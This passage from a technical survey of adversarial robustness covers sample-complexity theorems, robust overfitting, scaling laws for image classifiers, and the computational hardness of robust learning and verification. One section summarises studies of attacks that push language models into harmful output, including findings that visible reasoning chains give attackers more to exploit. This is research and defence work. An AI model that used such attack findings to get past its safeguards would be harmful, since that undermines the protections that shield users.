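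A better learning algorithm can't avoid the problem. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if θ is random, with independent normal components, every algorithm has an expected robust error of nearly one half until n reaches the order of ε²√d/log d. The proof starts from the best estimate of θ after n examples, whose components have standard deviation √(n/(σ²+n)). Given the training data, a new positive input follows a normal distribution centred on this estimate, and a new negative input follows the same distribution centred on minus the estimate. If no component of the estimate is larger than ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract the estimate from positive inputs and add it to negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

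The largest of d normal components is about √(2 ln d) standard deviations from zero, so this attack works until n is about ε²σ²/(2 ln d). Since σ² is of order √d, this gives the lower bound. With the numbers above and six training examples, a typical component of the estimate is 0.04, and the largest is below 0.25 with about 92% probability, so every algorithm's expected robust error is at least 46%.

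This result favours the view that robustness and accuracy are compatible. A classifier with θ as its weights would have almost no ordinary or robust error in the example, so the learner lacks only data. The result also supports Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio's view that generalisation does not require robustness, because a learner trained on a single sample is very accurate on new inputs but has no adversarial robustness.

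The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues also consider features that are always +1 or −1, each matching a fixed pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough to reach 1% ordinary error. Rounding every feature to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is then also enough to reach 1% robust error. Without the rounding, a linear classifier needs many more examples to reach that robust error.

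Pixels in MNIST are mostly close to black or white, and adding a similar rounding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of images it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. This fits the theory, but the formula can't predict how many photographs a network needs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so √d is only 55, and the shortage of data in practice has been much larger.

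### Closing the gap with unlabelled data

A robust classifier must give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of an input, and checking this requires no label. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues prove in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that unlabelled inputs can therefore supply nearly all the extra data that robustness requires in the Gaussian problem. Their method labels the extra inputs with an ordinary classifier, as Raghunathan and colleagues' self-training does, and then averages them as before.

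In the example above, a classifier trained on one labelled input labels 99.7% of new inputs correctly. Another 200 unlabelled inputs are then enough for a very low robust error. The method also works with much worse labels. If only two thirds are right, the correct and incorrect ones partly cancel, and the average is about θ/3 plus noise. The θ/3 term has the same direction as θ, and only the direction matters for a linear classifier. The wrong labels do little other harm because each label depends on all the features together, so it is almost unrelated to the noise in any one feature.

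The method needs inputs from the right distribution. If only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs belong to the two classes and the rest are noise, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs as it would without the noise. When half the inputs are relevant, it needs twice as many relevant inputs and four times as many in total.

Carmon and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs. Robust accuracy at radius 8 (on the 0–255 scale) reached 62.5% and ordinary accuracy 89.7%, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for TRADES without the extra images. On SVHN, they tested 531,000 additional images with and without their labels. The images alone raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, and the labels added at most one more. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) likewise reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the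 improvement that the same number of labelled images gave.

These experiments are good evidence that robustness and generalisation are compatible, since extra images raised both robust and standard accuracy. They also make the need for more data less discouraging, because unlabelled photographs are much cheaper than labelled ones.

### When more data widens the gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that extra data does not always help a robust learner catch up with an ordinary one on unperturbed inputs. The gap is the adversarially trained model's test loss on those inputs minus the ordinary model's. The data again come from two normally distributed classes. The loss, however, is −y⟨w, x⟩, the negative of the label times the score, and no weight may exceed a fixed size.

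One feature with mean μy is enough to show what happens. Let z be the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and let the weight range from −1 to 1. The ordinary learner sets the weight to +1 or −1, matching the sign of z. The robust learner does the same if |z| > ε. Otherwise it sets the weight to 0, because an attacker could more than cancel the feature's average contribution.

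Suppose μ = 1, the noise has standard deviation 2, and ε = 0.9. The gap is about 0.03 with one example, 0.38 with 16 and 0.06 with 1,000. More data widens the gap at first because the ordinary learner improves faster, but the robust learner's ordinary loss falls throughout.

With ε = 1.5, more data eventually makes the robust learner worse on ordinary inputs. In a small sample, z often exceeds 1.5 by chance, and the learner then uses the feature, usually with the correct sign. As the sample grows, z settles near 1 and the learner drops the feature. Its loss on ordinary inputs rises from about −0.30 with one example to −0.16 with 16 and −0.01 with 100.

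*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) also claims to prove that when ε is slightly smaller than μ, extra data first lowers the robust learner's ordinary loss, then raises it, then lowers it again. This does not follow from the paper's definitions. The pattern appears if the learner reverses the weight whenever z is smaller than ε, but a weight of 0 gives a lower robust training loss. With a weight of 0 in those cases, every additional example lowers the expected ordinary loss as long as ε is below μ.

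Their other example uses the 0-1 loss and doesn't have this problem. The data come in pairs, with a positive point a distance μ above a horizontal line and a negative point directly underneath, μ below the line. With no training data, the classifier's boundary is the line and its ordinary error is 0. If the attacker can move points by more than 2μ, protecting a positive training point means moving the boundary below its negative partner, so the classifier misclassifies the negative point. Each newly observed position adds another such mistake, and the ordinary error rises towards one half.

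In both cases where more data does harm, the attack is large enough to move a typical input into the other class. These examples support the view that robustness reduces accuracy, but only for problems where the classes overlap within the perturbation radius. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the classes in common image datasets do not overlap in this way. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy shrank as the labelled training set grew.

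### Robust overfitting

An engineer who can't get more data might try training for longer. In ordinary deep learning this is usually harmless, even after the network fits its training set perfectly. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the robust error on test images rises while the robust error on training images keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting. They compared the lowest robust test error reached during training with the error at the end.

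| Dataset | Radius (0–255 scale) | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the best result came shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of each training step). More gradual reductions delayed the overfitting but did not prevent it, and their best results were worse.

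The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked the robust error on them, and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% they would have got by using the test set to choose when to stop. Penalties on the weights and two common ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 unlabelled images clearly reduced the error, to 40.2%, which again suggests a shortage of data.

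Early stopping also explains much of the apparent robustness advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training. The reported robust error of TRADES on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which looked like a large improvement. With the same type of network and the same attack, Rice and colleagues reached 42.3% by stopping plain adversarial training early. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its error rose to 50.6%. The TRADES result is therefore weaker evidence that a better training objective eases the trade-off.

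In a series of networks of increasing width, the lowest robust test error kept falling as the networks grew. However, every network became less robust when training continued past its best point.

The most convincing recent explanation is that networks memorise noise in training examples they can't learn in any other way. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked test images that a network classified robustly at its best point in training but not at the end. The final network still labelled the unperturbed images correctly, but much smaller changes could fool it. It had kept the useful features but added weight on noise, which an attacker could exploit. Robust test error can therefore rise without a rise in ordinary test error. In the Gaussian example, too, noise in the weights cancels on ordinary inputs but adds up under attack.

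Two other papers fit this account. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that hard examples become harder to learn as the perturbation radius grows, and that adversarial training learns them mainly by memorisation. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is severe at a radius of 8 and much milder at 2, as one would expect if larger radii leave more examples that a network can only memorise. But memorisation is not always harmful. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives conditions under which a simplified transformer's robust test error exceeds its ordinary test error only by an amount that grows with the perturbation radius and the model's complexity.

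Robust overfitting challenges the view that robustness is what makes learning generalise. As training continues, the network becomes more robust around its training images but less robust around new ones, so robustness at the training points does not by itself carry over to other points. Xu and Mannor's bound still holds, because it concerns the ordinary loss and requires similar losses across whole cells, not just within a small radius of each training image.

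### Scaling laws for image classifiers

By 2024, researchers were training robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on tens of millions of synthetic images from generative models. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach could go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of images, they fitted the test loss to

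$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Larger networks reduce the first term and more images reduce the second. E is the loss that would remain if network size and the number of images were both unlimited. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, and E is lower when the resemblance is closer. The loss combines performance on ordinary and attacked images, as in TRADES.

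With good synthetic images, the best way to use more computation was to increase the size of the network and the number of images at about the same rate. A hundredfold increase in computation would allow a network about nine times as large and about eleven times as many images. The previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation it used. A network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher in robust accuracy with the same amount of computation.

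Their best classifier, trained on 500 million images, reached 93.7% ordinary accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at radius 8, about three points above the previous robustness record. The fitted law predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, mostly because of the search for perturbations.

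To test whether the ceiling was real, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best classifier got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because people could no longer recognise the original class. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

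The match between the two ceilings is less impressive than it looks. The predicted ceiling extrapolates from robust accuracies in the seventies to unlimited resources, and the human ceiling comes from three people who already knew the project and saw attacks designed to fool the network, not people. But the invalid images are direct evidence that the usual radius is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. Yang and colleagues' distance measurements could not have revealed this, because they compare images in the dataset with one another, and an attack can produce an image that resembles another class without being close to any existing photograph of it. The critics who say that attacks can change the correct answer seem to be right for about 7% of the test images, but in the network's other 1,902 mistakes the correct answer had not changed.

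Progress since then has been slow. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison has 75.3% robust accuracy and 93.6% ordinary accuracy. Its robust accuracy is only 1.6 points higher than that of Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier, and it uses the same basic design. The comparison's newest entries date from 2024, so later classifiers may do better. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier first, so the published rankings differ on the record, but only by a small margin.

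Harder datasets are further from being solved. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and only 500 training images for each, the robust classifiers in Bunzel's comparison have an average robust accuracy of 32%. On ordinary images, they are 17.5 percentage points less accurate than similar networks with ordinary training, a gap more than twice as large as on CIFAR-10. A shortage of training data could explain these results, though a hundred classes are also harder to tell apart than ten.

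Scale helps more against changes that nobody has optimised to cause mistakes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested vision models on random noise, partly covered images, common image corruptions and artistic renderings. On its fitted line, the failure rate falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50% for a ResNet-50 to below 15% for the largest model. The paper calls these changes adversarial attacks, but its failure rate is an average over fixed changes, not the rate under the worst change an attacker could find. The result therefore provides little evidence about the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted.

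The image results suggest that robustness and ordinary accuracy do not inherently conflict, because larger networks and more data have improved robust accuracy while keeping ordinary accuracy above 93%. But they do not suggest that scale alone will make networks fully robust. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness suggested that networks might be too small, but the law fitted to CIFAR-10 results predicts a ceiling on robust accuracy however large networks become.

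### Do larger language models resist attacks better?

There is no agreed perturbation radius for text, so researchers measure how often attacks succeed or how much effort they take. This makes results from different studies hard to compare. Most of the studies below used open models much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Making a model larger does not reliably make it more robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to make a model produce harmful output. Its results for versions of one model with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters agreed with earlier work, in which larger models were not consistently more robust, while attackers who spent more computation succeeded predictably more often. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score the answers of other models during training.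 The version with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 and 8 billion, and one kind of attack succeeded more often as size increased. All three had trained on 26 million human or automated comparisons of answers, so a large amount of ordinary training data had not made the largest model the most robust.

Size seems to matter more after adversarial training. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studied models that search for relevant documents. Their resistance to attack followed no clear trend without adversarial training, but when they were trained this way, both robustness and search quality improved with model size and the amount of data, closely following a fitted law. Of the language-model results, this one fits the compatibility view best, because the same changes improved both properties.

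*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 language models by putting a few labelled examples in the prompt, flipping some of the labels, and measuring how many wrong labels each model could tolerate. Models with greater capacity generally tolerated more, although one with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion. Models with less than 70% accuracy on clean prompts had almost no tolerance. A model must be able to learn from correct examples before it can tolerate wrong ones, so part of the trend reflects general ability. This tolerance is closer to the older statistical meaning of "robust", resistance to corrupted data, than to adversarial robustness.

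Results on harmless changes to the input favour larger models more, up to a point. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) changed how models split text into the short pieces they process, without changing the text itself. On mathematics problems in several languages, this lowered the score of a model with 4 billion parameters by 21% and the score of a model with 14 billion by 16%. The two models scored almost equally on normally split text, so here robustness improved without a gain in accuracy.

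*FLUKE* (2025) tested three versions of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems with small linguistic changes. Lower scores mean greater robustness.

| Change to the problem | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Punctuation | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Active or passive voice | 11% | 2% | 6% |
| Negation | 22% | 17% | 18% |
| Average of all 11 changes | 10.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

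The paper describes the effect of size beyond 70 billion parameters as diminishing, but the largest model did slightly worse on average than the middle one. Differences of a few points may be due to chance. The large improvement from 8 to 70 billion parameters is less likely to be, as is the persistent difficulty with negation at every size.

These two tests measure consistency under small changes, not resistance to the worst change an attacker could find, so accuracy under attack could be much lower. Even without an attacker, high accuracy does not guarantee consistency. A model that is right 97% of the time, with each try independent of the others, would get five tries in a row right only about 86% of the time.

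### Thinking time

A language model can also use more computation by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning made them more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero. Extra reasoning did not help in some important cases. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, and the researchers did not adapt the reasoning to the type of attack.

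This is encouraging for the compatibility view because it avoids the training that makes image classifiers less accurate. It also suggests that some failures come from too little computation before answering, rather than from gaps in what the model has learned. An image classifier with a fixed amount of computation per image cannot fix failures of this kind.

The benefit of longer reasoning depends on whether the attacker can see it. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that more reasoning made smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust as long as the reasoning stayed hidden. When the attacker had access to the reasoning, more of it consistently made the models less robust. A longer chain of reasoning gives an attacker more text in which to find or cause a failure. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial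 defence, because models that use outside tools while reasoning remain vulnerable, and attackers may be able to extract hidden reasoning.

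## Can a robust classifier be found and checked efficiently?

An engineer can fail to find a robust classifier, or to show that it is robust, for three reasons. The training data may not identify one, the search may take too much computation, or the engineer may have one and be unable to prove it. More data helps only with the first problem. For each problem, theorists have constructed tasks on which it is unavoidable. They have also constructed a few tasks on which efficient algorithms provably succeed. It is much less clear which of these tasks resemble real ones.

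### Why minimising robust training error can fail

A learner normally chooses from a fixed class of functions, such as all linear classifiers. In ordinary classification, a class is learnable if it has finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit on how many points it can label in every possible way. With enough examples, the function with the lowest training error then has nearly the lowest test error in the class, whatever the distribution. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that every such class is also learnable for robust error, against any kind of perturbation. But minimising the robust training error, as adversarial training tries to do, does not always work.

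An example of how it can fail starts with 300 inputs that are too far apart for an attacker to turn one into another. Each function in the class has a weak spot near 100 of these inputs, a single point within the attacker's reach where it answers −1, and it answers +1 everywhere else. The class contains one function for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two functions share a weak spot. Its VC dimension is at most 1, because two points can both get the label −1 only if they are weak spots of the same function, and then no function gives them different labels.

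Suppose one of these functions is picked at random, and the data come only from the 200 inputs near which it has no weak spot, all labelled +1. After 100 training examples, many functions in the class have a robust training error of 0, because their weak spots are all near unseen inputs. But at least half of the unseen inputs belong to the 200 that can occur. On average, the learner's function is therefore vulnerable at 50 or more of the 200, which is a robust error of at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues combine examples of this kind, of every size, into a single class of VC dimension 1. No number of examples is enough for a learner that must return a function from this class.

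The function that always outputs +1 would have no robust error here, but it is not in the class. An improper learner, which may return functions from outside the class, can build it by taking the majority vote of any three functions in the class, since at most one of them outputs −1 at any given point.

Montasser and colleagues' general method also produces a majority vote. The learner first minimises the robust training error on many small subsets of the training set to produce a pool of candidate classifiers. It then uses boosting, a standard way of combining weak classifiers, to select candidates so that most of them are right at every permitted perturbation of every training example. A small number of training examples determines the whole vote, so the rest can serve almost as fresh test data, and the low robust error carries over to new inputs.

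For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the number of examples this method needs grows roughly with d². For some other classes, the number needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the VC dimension, so a class of VC dimension 20 could require tens of millions of examples. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, avoid this exponential growth when the learner has all the test inputs in advance, though they compare the learner with a weaker benchmark.

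The failure of robust training error is a worst case. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a learner can stay inside the class if a second condition holds. Each function has a weak spot, the set of inputs from which an attacker can reach a different answer, and the collection of these sets must also have finite VC dimension. According to the paper, this is probably true of most natural classes and perturbations. It fails in the example because the weak spots can single out almost any group of inputs. The theorem of Montasser and colleagues therefore shows that VC dimension alone cannot justify adversarial training, but not that adversarial training is the wrong method for neural networks.

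### Simple rules that need too many examples

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) defines robust error by comparing the prediction at a perturbed input with that input's own correct label, rather than with the original input's label. This answers the objection that an attack may change the correct answer, and it gives the true function a robust error of 0. But it also requires the learner to know the correct answer at inputs that may never occur in the data.

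Suppose inputs are strings of bits, and the label equals either the first bit or the second. If these two bits always agree in the data, a learner cannot tell from any number of examples which one determines the label. An attacker who flips one of them creates an input on which the two rules disagree, so any learned function has a robust error of at least one half under one of the rules. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to every non-trivial class of functions. If the data can follow any distribution, an attacker who flips a single bit makes robust learning impossible with a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

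Their other example does not need an unusual distribution. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs "yes" only if certain bits are all 1, as when a bank approves a loan only if every required document is present. Suppose each input is 1,000 random bits and the rule requires 40 particular bits to be 1. About one input in a trillion satisfies the rule, so a million training examples will almost certainly all be labelled "no" and give no clue about which bits matter.

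Suppose an attacker can flip 20 bits, which is 2% of the input, and consider two possible rules that share no required bits. For 56% of inputs, at least 20 of the second rule's 40 bits are already 1, so the attacker can set the rest to 1. The correct answer is then "yes" under the second rule and still "no" under the first. Whatever the learned function answers, it is wrong under one of them, so its robust error averages at least 28% over the two rules. Its ordinary error can be as low as one in a trillion, because "no" is the correct answer for almost every input.

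Gourdeau and colleagues prove that conjunctions, rules that output "yes" only when every required bit is 1, can be robustly learned from a polynomial number of random examples only if the attacker can flip at most about log n of the n input bits. Below that threshold, they are learnable whenever flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits and the rule requires ten of them, so that about one random input in 1,000 satisfies it. The learner can start by assuming that every bit is required, then drop each bit that is 0 in a "yes" example. Each "yes" example eliminates about half of the remaining irrelevant bits, so 20 "yes" examples, or about 20,000 examples in all, will usually identify the rule. If the rule requires many bits, an attacker with few flips can rarely make an input satisfy it, so the learner can safely answer "no"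 every time.

This result depends heavily on the definition of robustness. Under the usual definition, always answering "no" is almost perfectly robust in the 40-bit example, since nearly every original label is "no". The result also depends on the learner getting only random examples. A learner who could ask for the correct answer to any input would need just 1,000 questions, starting from a string of ones and switching off one bit at a time.

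### Robust classifiers that no efficient algorithm can find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They argue for the computational explanation and against the one based on data.

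The bound on data comes from a counting argument. If a set of F candidate classifiers is guaranteed to contain a robust one, then a number of examples proportional to ln F is enough to find one with low robust error by comparing their robust training errors. With 2^1,000 candidates and a target robust error of 1%, this takes on the order of 70,000 examples. But nobody can compare 2^1,000 candidates one at a time, so the question is whether a faster method exists.

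One task provably has no fast method in the statistical query model. A learner in this model can get the average of any quantity over the data distribution, with a small error, but has no access to individual examples. The model covers most standard methods, including logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent, because they need only averages over the data.

In the task, the inputs of both classes look like normally distributed noise in nearly every direction, but in a few hidden directions they cluster around closely spaced values, like the teeth of a comb. The teeth of one class lie in the gaps of the other. A classifier that uses the hidden directions can separate the classes robustly, because the small gaps add up across directions. To find those directions, a learner has to detect that the data are not normal noise. But the combs match normal noise in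 their mean, variance and many higher moments, so a query for an average reveals almost nothing unless it points in nearly the right directions. Each query rules out only a tiny fraction of the exponentially many possible choices of directions.

Bubeck and colleagues then add one more feature, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. An ordinary learner can be perfectly accurate with this feature alone. An attacker who can move inputs by more than ρ can erase it, so a robust learner still has to find the hidden directions. With d features, on the order of d examples contain enough information to find these directions, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with a power of d.

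This theorem depends on no unproven assumption, so no future algorithm can refute it, but an algorithm outside the model might still solve the task. The only problems Bubeck and colleagues knew of at the time that were this hard in the model but easy outside it involved solving linear equations over finite fields. The robust classifier in the task also withstands only perturbations of length slightly below √(log d), while the inputs have length about √d.

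Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, remove both limitations but need a cryptographic assumption. In their task, one class consists of random strings of bits. The other consists of strings from the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The generator uses a number N that is the product of two large primes. It starts from a square modulo N, repeatedly takes square roots modulo N, and outputs 1 for each odd root and 0 for each even one. With N = 77 and a starting value of 4, the first roots are 9, 25 and 16, so the output begins 1, 1, 0. (The square of 9 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77.)

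Each generated string comes with its seed. Anyone who knows the two primes, here 7 and 11, can recompute the string from the seed and recognise it. Without the primes, no efficient algorithm can tell the string from random bits if the quadratic residuosity assumption is true. This assumption is that nobody can efficiently distinguish squares modulo N from certain non-squares without knowing the factors of N.

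If seeds have 3,000 bits and strings have 30,000, a random string almost certainly differs from every generated string in more than 9,000 places, so a classifier could withstand 4,500 flipped bits. The published proof that such a classifier can also be fast is incomplete, because an attacker who corrupts the seed defeats a classifier that recomputes the string from it. Storing the seed in an error-correcting code fixes this by letting the classifier repair the damage. As before, adding a feature that reveals the label makes ordinary learning trivial. A fast and very robust classifier then exists, and a modest number of examples would be enough to identify it, but every efficient learner has robust accuracy close to chance on some version of the task.

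*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, shows how to turn any ordinary learner for a class into a robust one. The number of times the method runs the ordinary learner grows only with the logarithm of the number of permitted perturbations. This does not conflict with the preceding result, because the method needs an ordinary learner that works on every distribution the class can label, including distributions of perturbed examples. A learner that reads the label from the extra feature does not meet this requirement, since it fails when an attacker tampers with that feature.

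### Whether the assumptions still hold

Anyone who could factor large numbers quickly could refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, and in November 2026 an AI company was rumoured to have found a way. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traced the rumours partly to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and partly to six AI-generated papers from Google Research. A security executive cited in the article says the papers establish the running time of the existing factoring method and give no faster one. A day later, EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reported that Aaronson had rejected the rumour of a practical method. Google DeepMind's AI agents did make 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper to attack that month, but Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper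 to Attack* (2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether factoring or quadratic residuosity is affected. Nobody has publicly refuted the assumption that these problems are hard, but it is less certain than it was in 2018.

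The case for computational hardness does not depend on this assumption alone. Gourdeau and colleagues show how to turn any problem that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense into one that is easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. They repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times and add the correct label as a final bit. With 100-bit inputs and k = 2, the new inputs have 501 bits. An ordinary learner can read the label from the last bit. An attacker who can flip k bits can change that bit, but can't change most of the 2k + 1 copies of any other bit. A robust learner therefore has to work out the label from the rest of the input, which means solving the original hard problem.

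Any hard learning problem is enough for this construction, and such problems exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the new weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. If those standards are secure, then one-way functions exist, and so do tasks for which robust learning takes too much computation.

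### Efficient algorithms for well-behaved data

Robust learning can be efficient if the inputs follow a well-behaved distribution. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) studies halfspaces, which are linear classifiers. A classifier's boundary volume is the probability that an input lies within r of the decision boundary. This is the same as Zhang and colleagues' boundary error, except that it also counts misclassified inputs. For a single halfspace, the boundary volume is at most a constant times r, so halfspaces are naturally robust to small perturbations.

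The fastest known way of learning a halfspace from arbitrarily labelled data returns the sign of a polynomial rather than a halfspace, and this can be very fragile. For example, the sign of the product of 100 normally distributed features flips whenever one feature changes sign, and for 55% of inputs at least one feature lies within 0.01 of zero. Only 0.8% of inputs lie that close to a halfspace's boundary when the boundary passes through the origin. Leaving the class of halfspaces therefore puts robustness at risk, whereas in Montasser and colleagues' example a learner had to leave the class to be robust.

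Lange and Vasilyan solve this in three steps. They fit a polynomial under constraints that stop random noise from changing its value too often. They then convert its values into labels, using different cut-offs in up to four regions of the input space. Finally, they change the label of any point that disagrees with most of the points around it. The labels can be arbitrary, but the inputs must come from a log-concave distribution with equal variance in every direction and no heavy tails. The user chooses how much extra error, ε, to accept. The classifier's test error is then within a constant times ε of the best halfspace's, and its boundary volume is at most a constant times (r + ε).

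The running time is about d^(1/ε²), ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, so theorists call it efficient, but with d = 100 features and ε = 0.1 it comes to about 10^200 steps. A lower bound in the statistical query model shows that methods based on averages can't do much better, even without the robustness requirement. So in this setting, requiring robustness adds almost nothing to the running time, which is already prohibitive without it.

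Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, extended the result in November 2026 to every kind of function with a limited boundary. They assume normally distributed inputs and a number K such that the boundary volume is at most Kr for every r. K is a constant for balls, grows like √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces, and can reach the order of d^(1/4) for convex sets. The labels can again be arbitrary. The algorithm returns a classifier whose boundary volume is at most a constant times Kr and whose test error is within ε of the lowest that any function with this K can reach. Its running time is

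$$d^{\,\tilde O\left(K^2/\varepsilon^2\,+\,K^4r^2/\varepsilon^4\right)},$$

where the tilde hides logarithms. When Kr is no larger than about ε, the first term dominates, and the time again nearly matches the lower bound for ordinary learning.

The obvious approach would be to look for a polynomial that fits the labels and varies little within distance r of a typical input, much as TRADES does for networks. But computing how much a polynomial can vary within a ball is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead search for a polynomial Q(x, a) with one additional variable a, and require that

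$$\|\nabla_x Q(x,a)\| \le \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

Moving x by some distance then changes Q by no more than raising a by the same distance does. So for every point x′ within r of x, Q(x′, 0) lies between Q(x, −r) and Q(x, r). The difference between these two numbers is easy to compute and limits how much the polynomial Q(x, 0) can vary within the radius. For a linear function with weights w, Q(x, a) = ⟨w, x⟩ + ‖w‖a meets the condition exactly. The algorithm enforces the condition only approximately and on average, then smooths the polynomial to compensate.

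Lange and colleagues present the result as evidence that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when inputs are normally distributed. This is true when the comparison is with the most accurate robust function. If a fragile function is more accurate, as in Tsipras and colleagues' construction, the theorem does not guarantee a classifier that matches its accuracy.

### Why exact checking is hard

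An engineer may want to know whether any point within the perturbation radius of an image changes a trained network's prediction. For a ReLU network, an algorithm can always find the answer, because the network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of the input space. For some other kinds of function, no algorithm can, because the question concerns infinitely many points. Even for ReLU networks the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also give fast methods for thousands of logic, scheduling and routing problems that have no known fast method.

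To see why, take a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables and conditions such as "a or b or not c". Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and let the attacker start with every input at ½ and change each by up to ½. For the condition above, one ReLU unit computes

$$\max\big(0,\;1-a-b-(1-c)\big),$$

which is 1 if all three parts of the condition fail and 0 if any of them holds. A few more units add min(x, 1 − x) for every input x, which is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. At a solution of the puzzle, the total over all conditions and inputs is 0. If there is no solution, the total is at least 1 everywhere. Now let the network answer "positive" whenever the total is above ½, as it is at the starting point. The attacker can change this answer only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that always answered correctly could solve every such puzzle.

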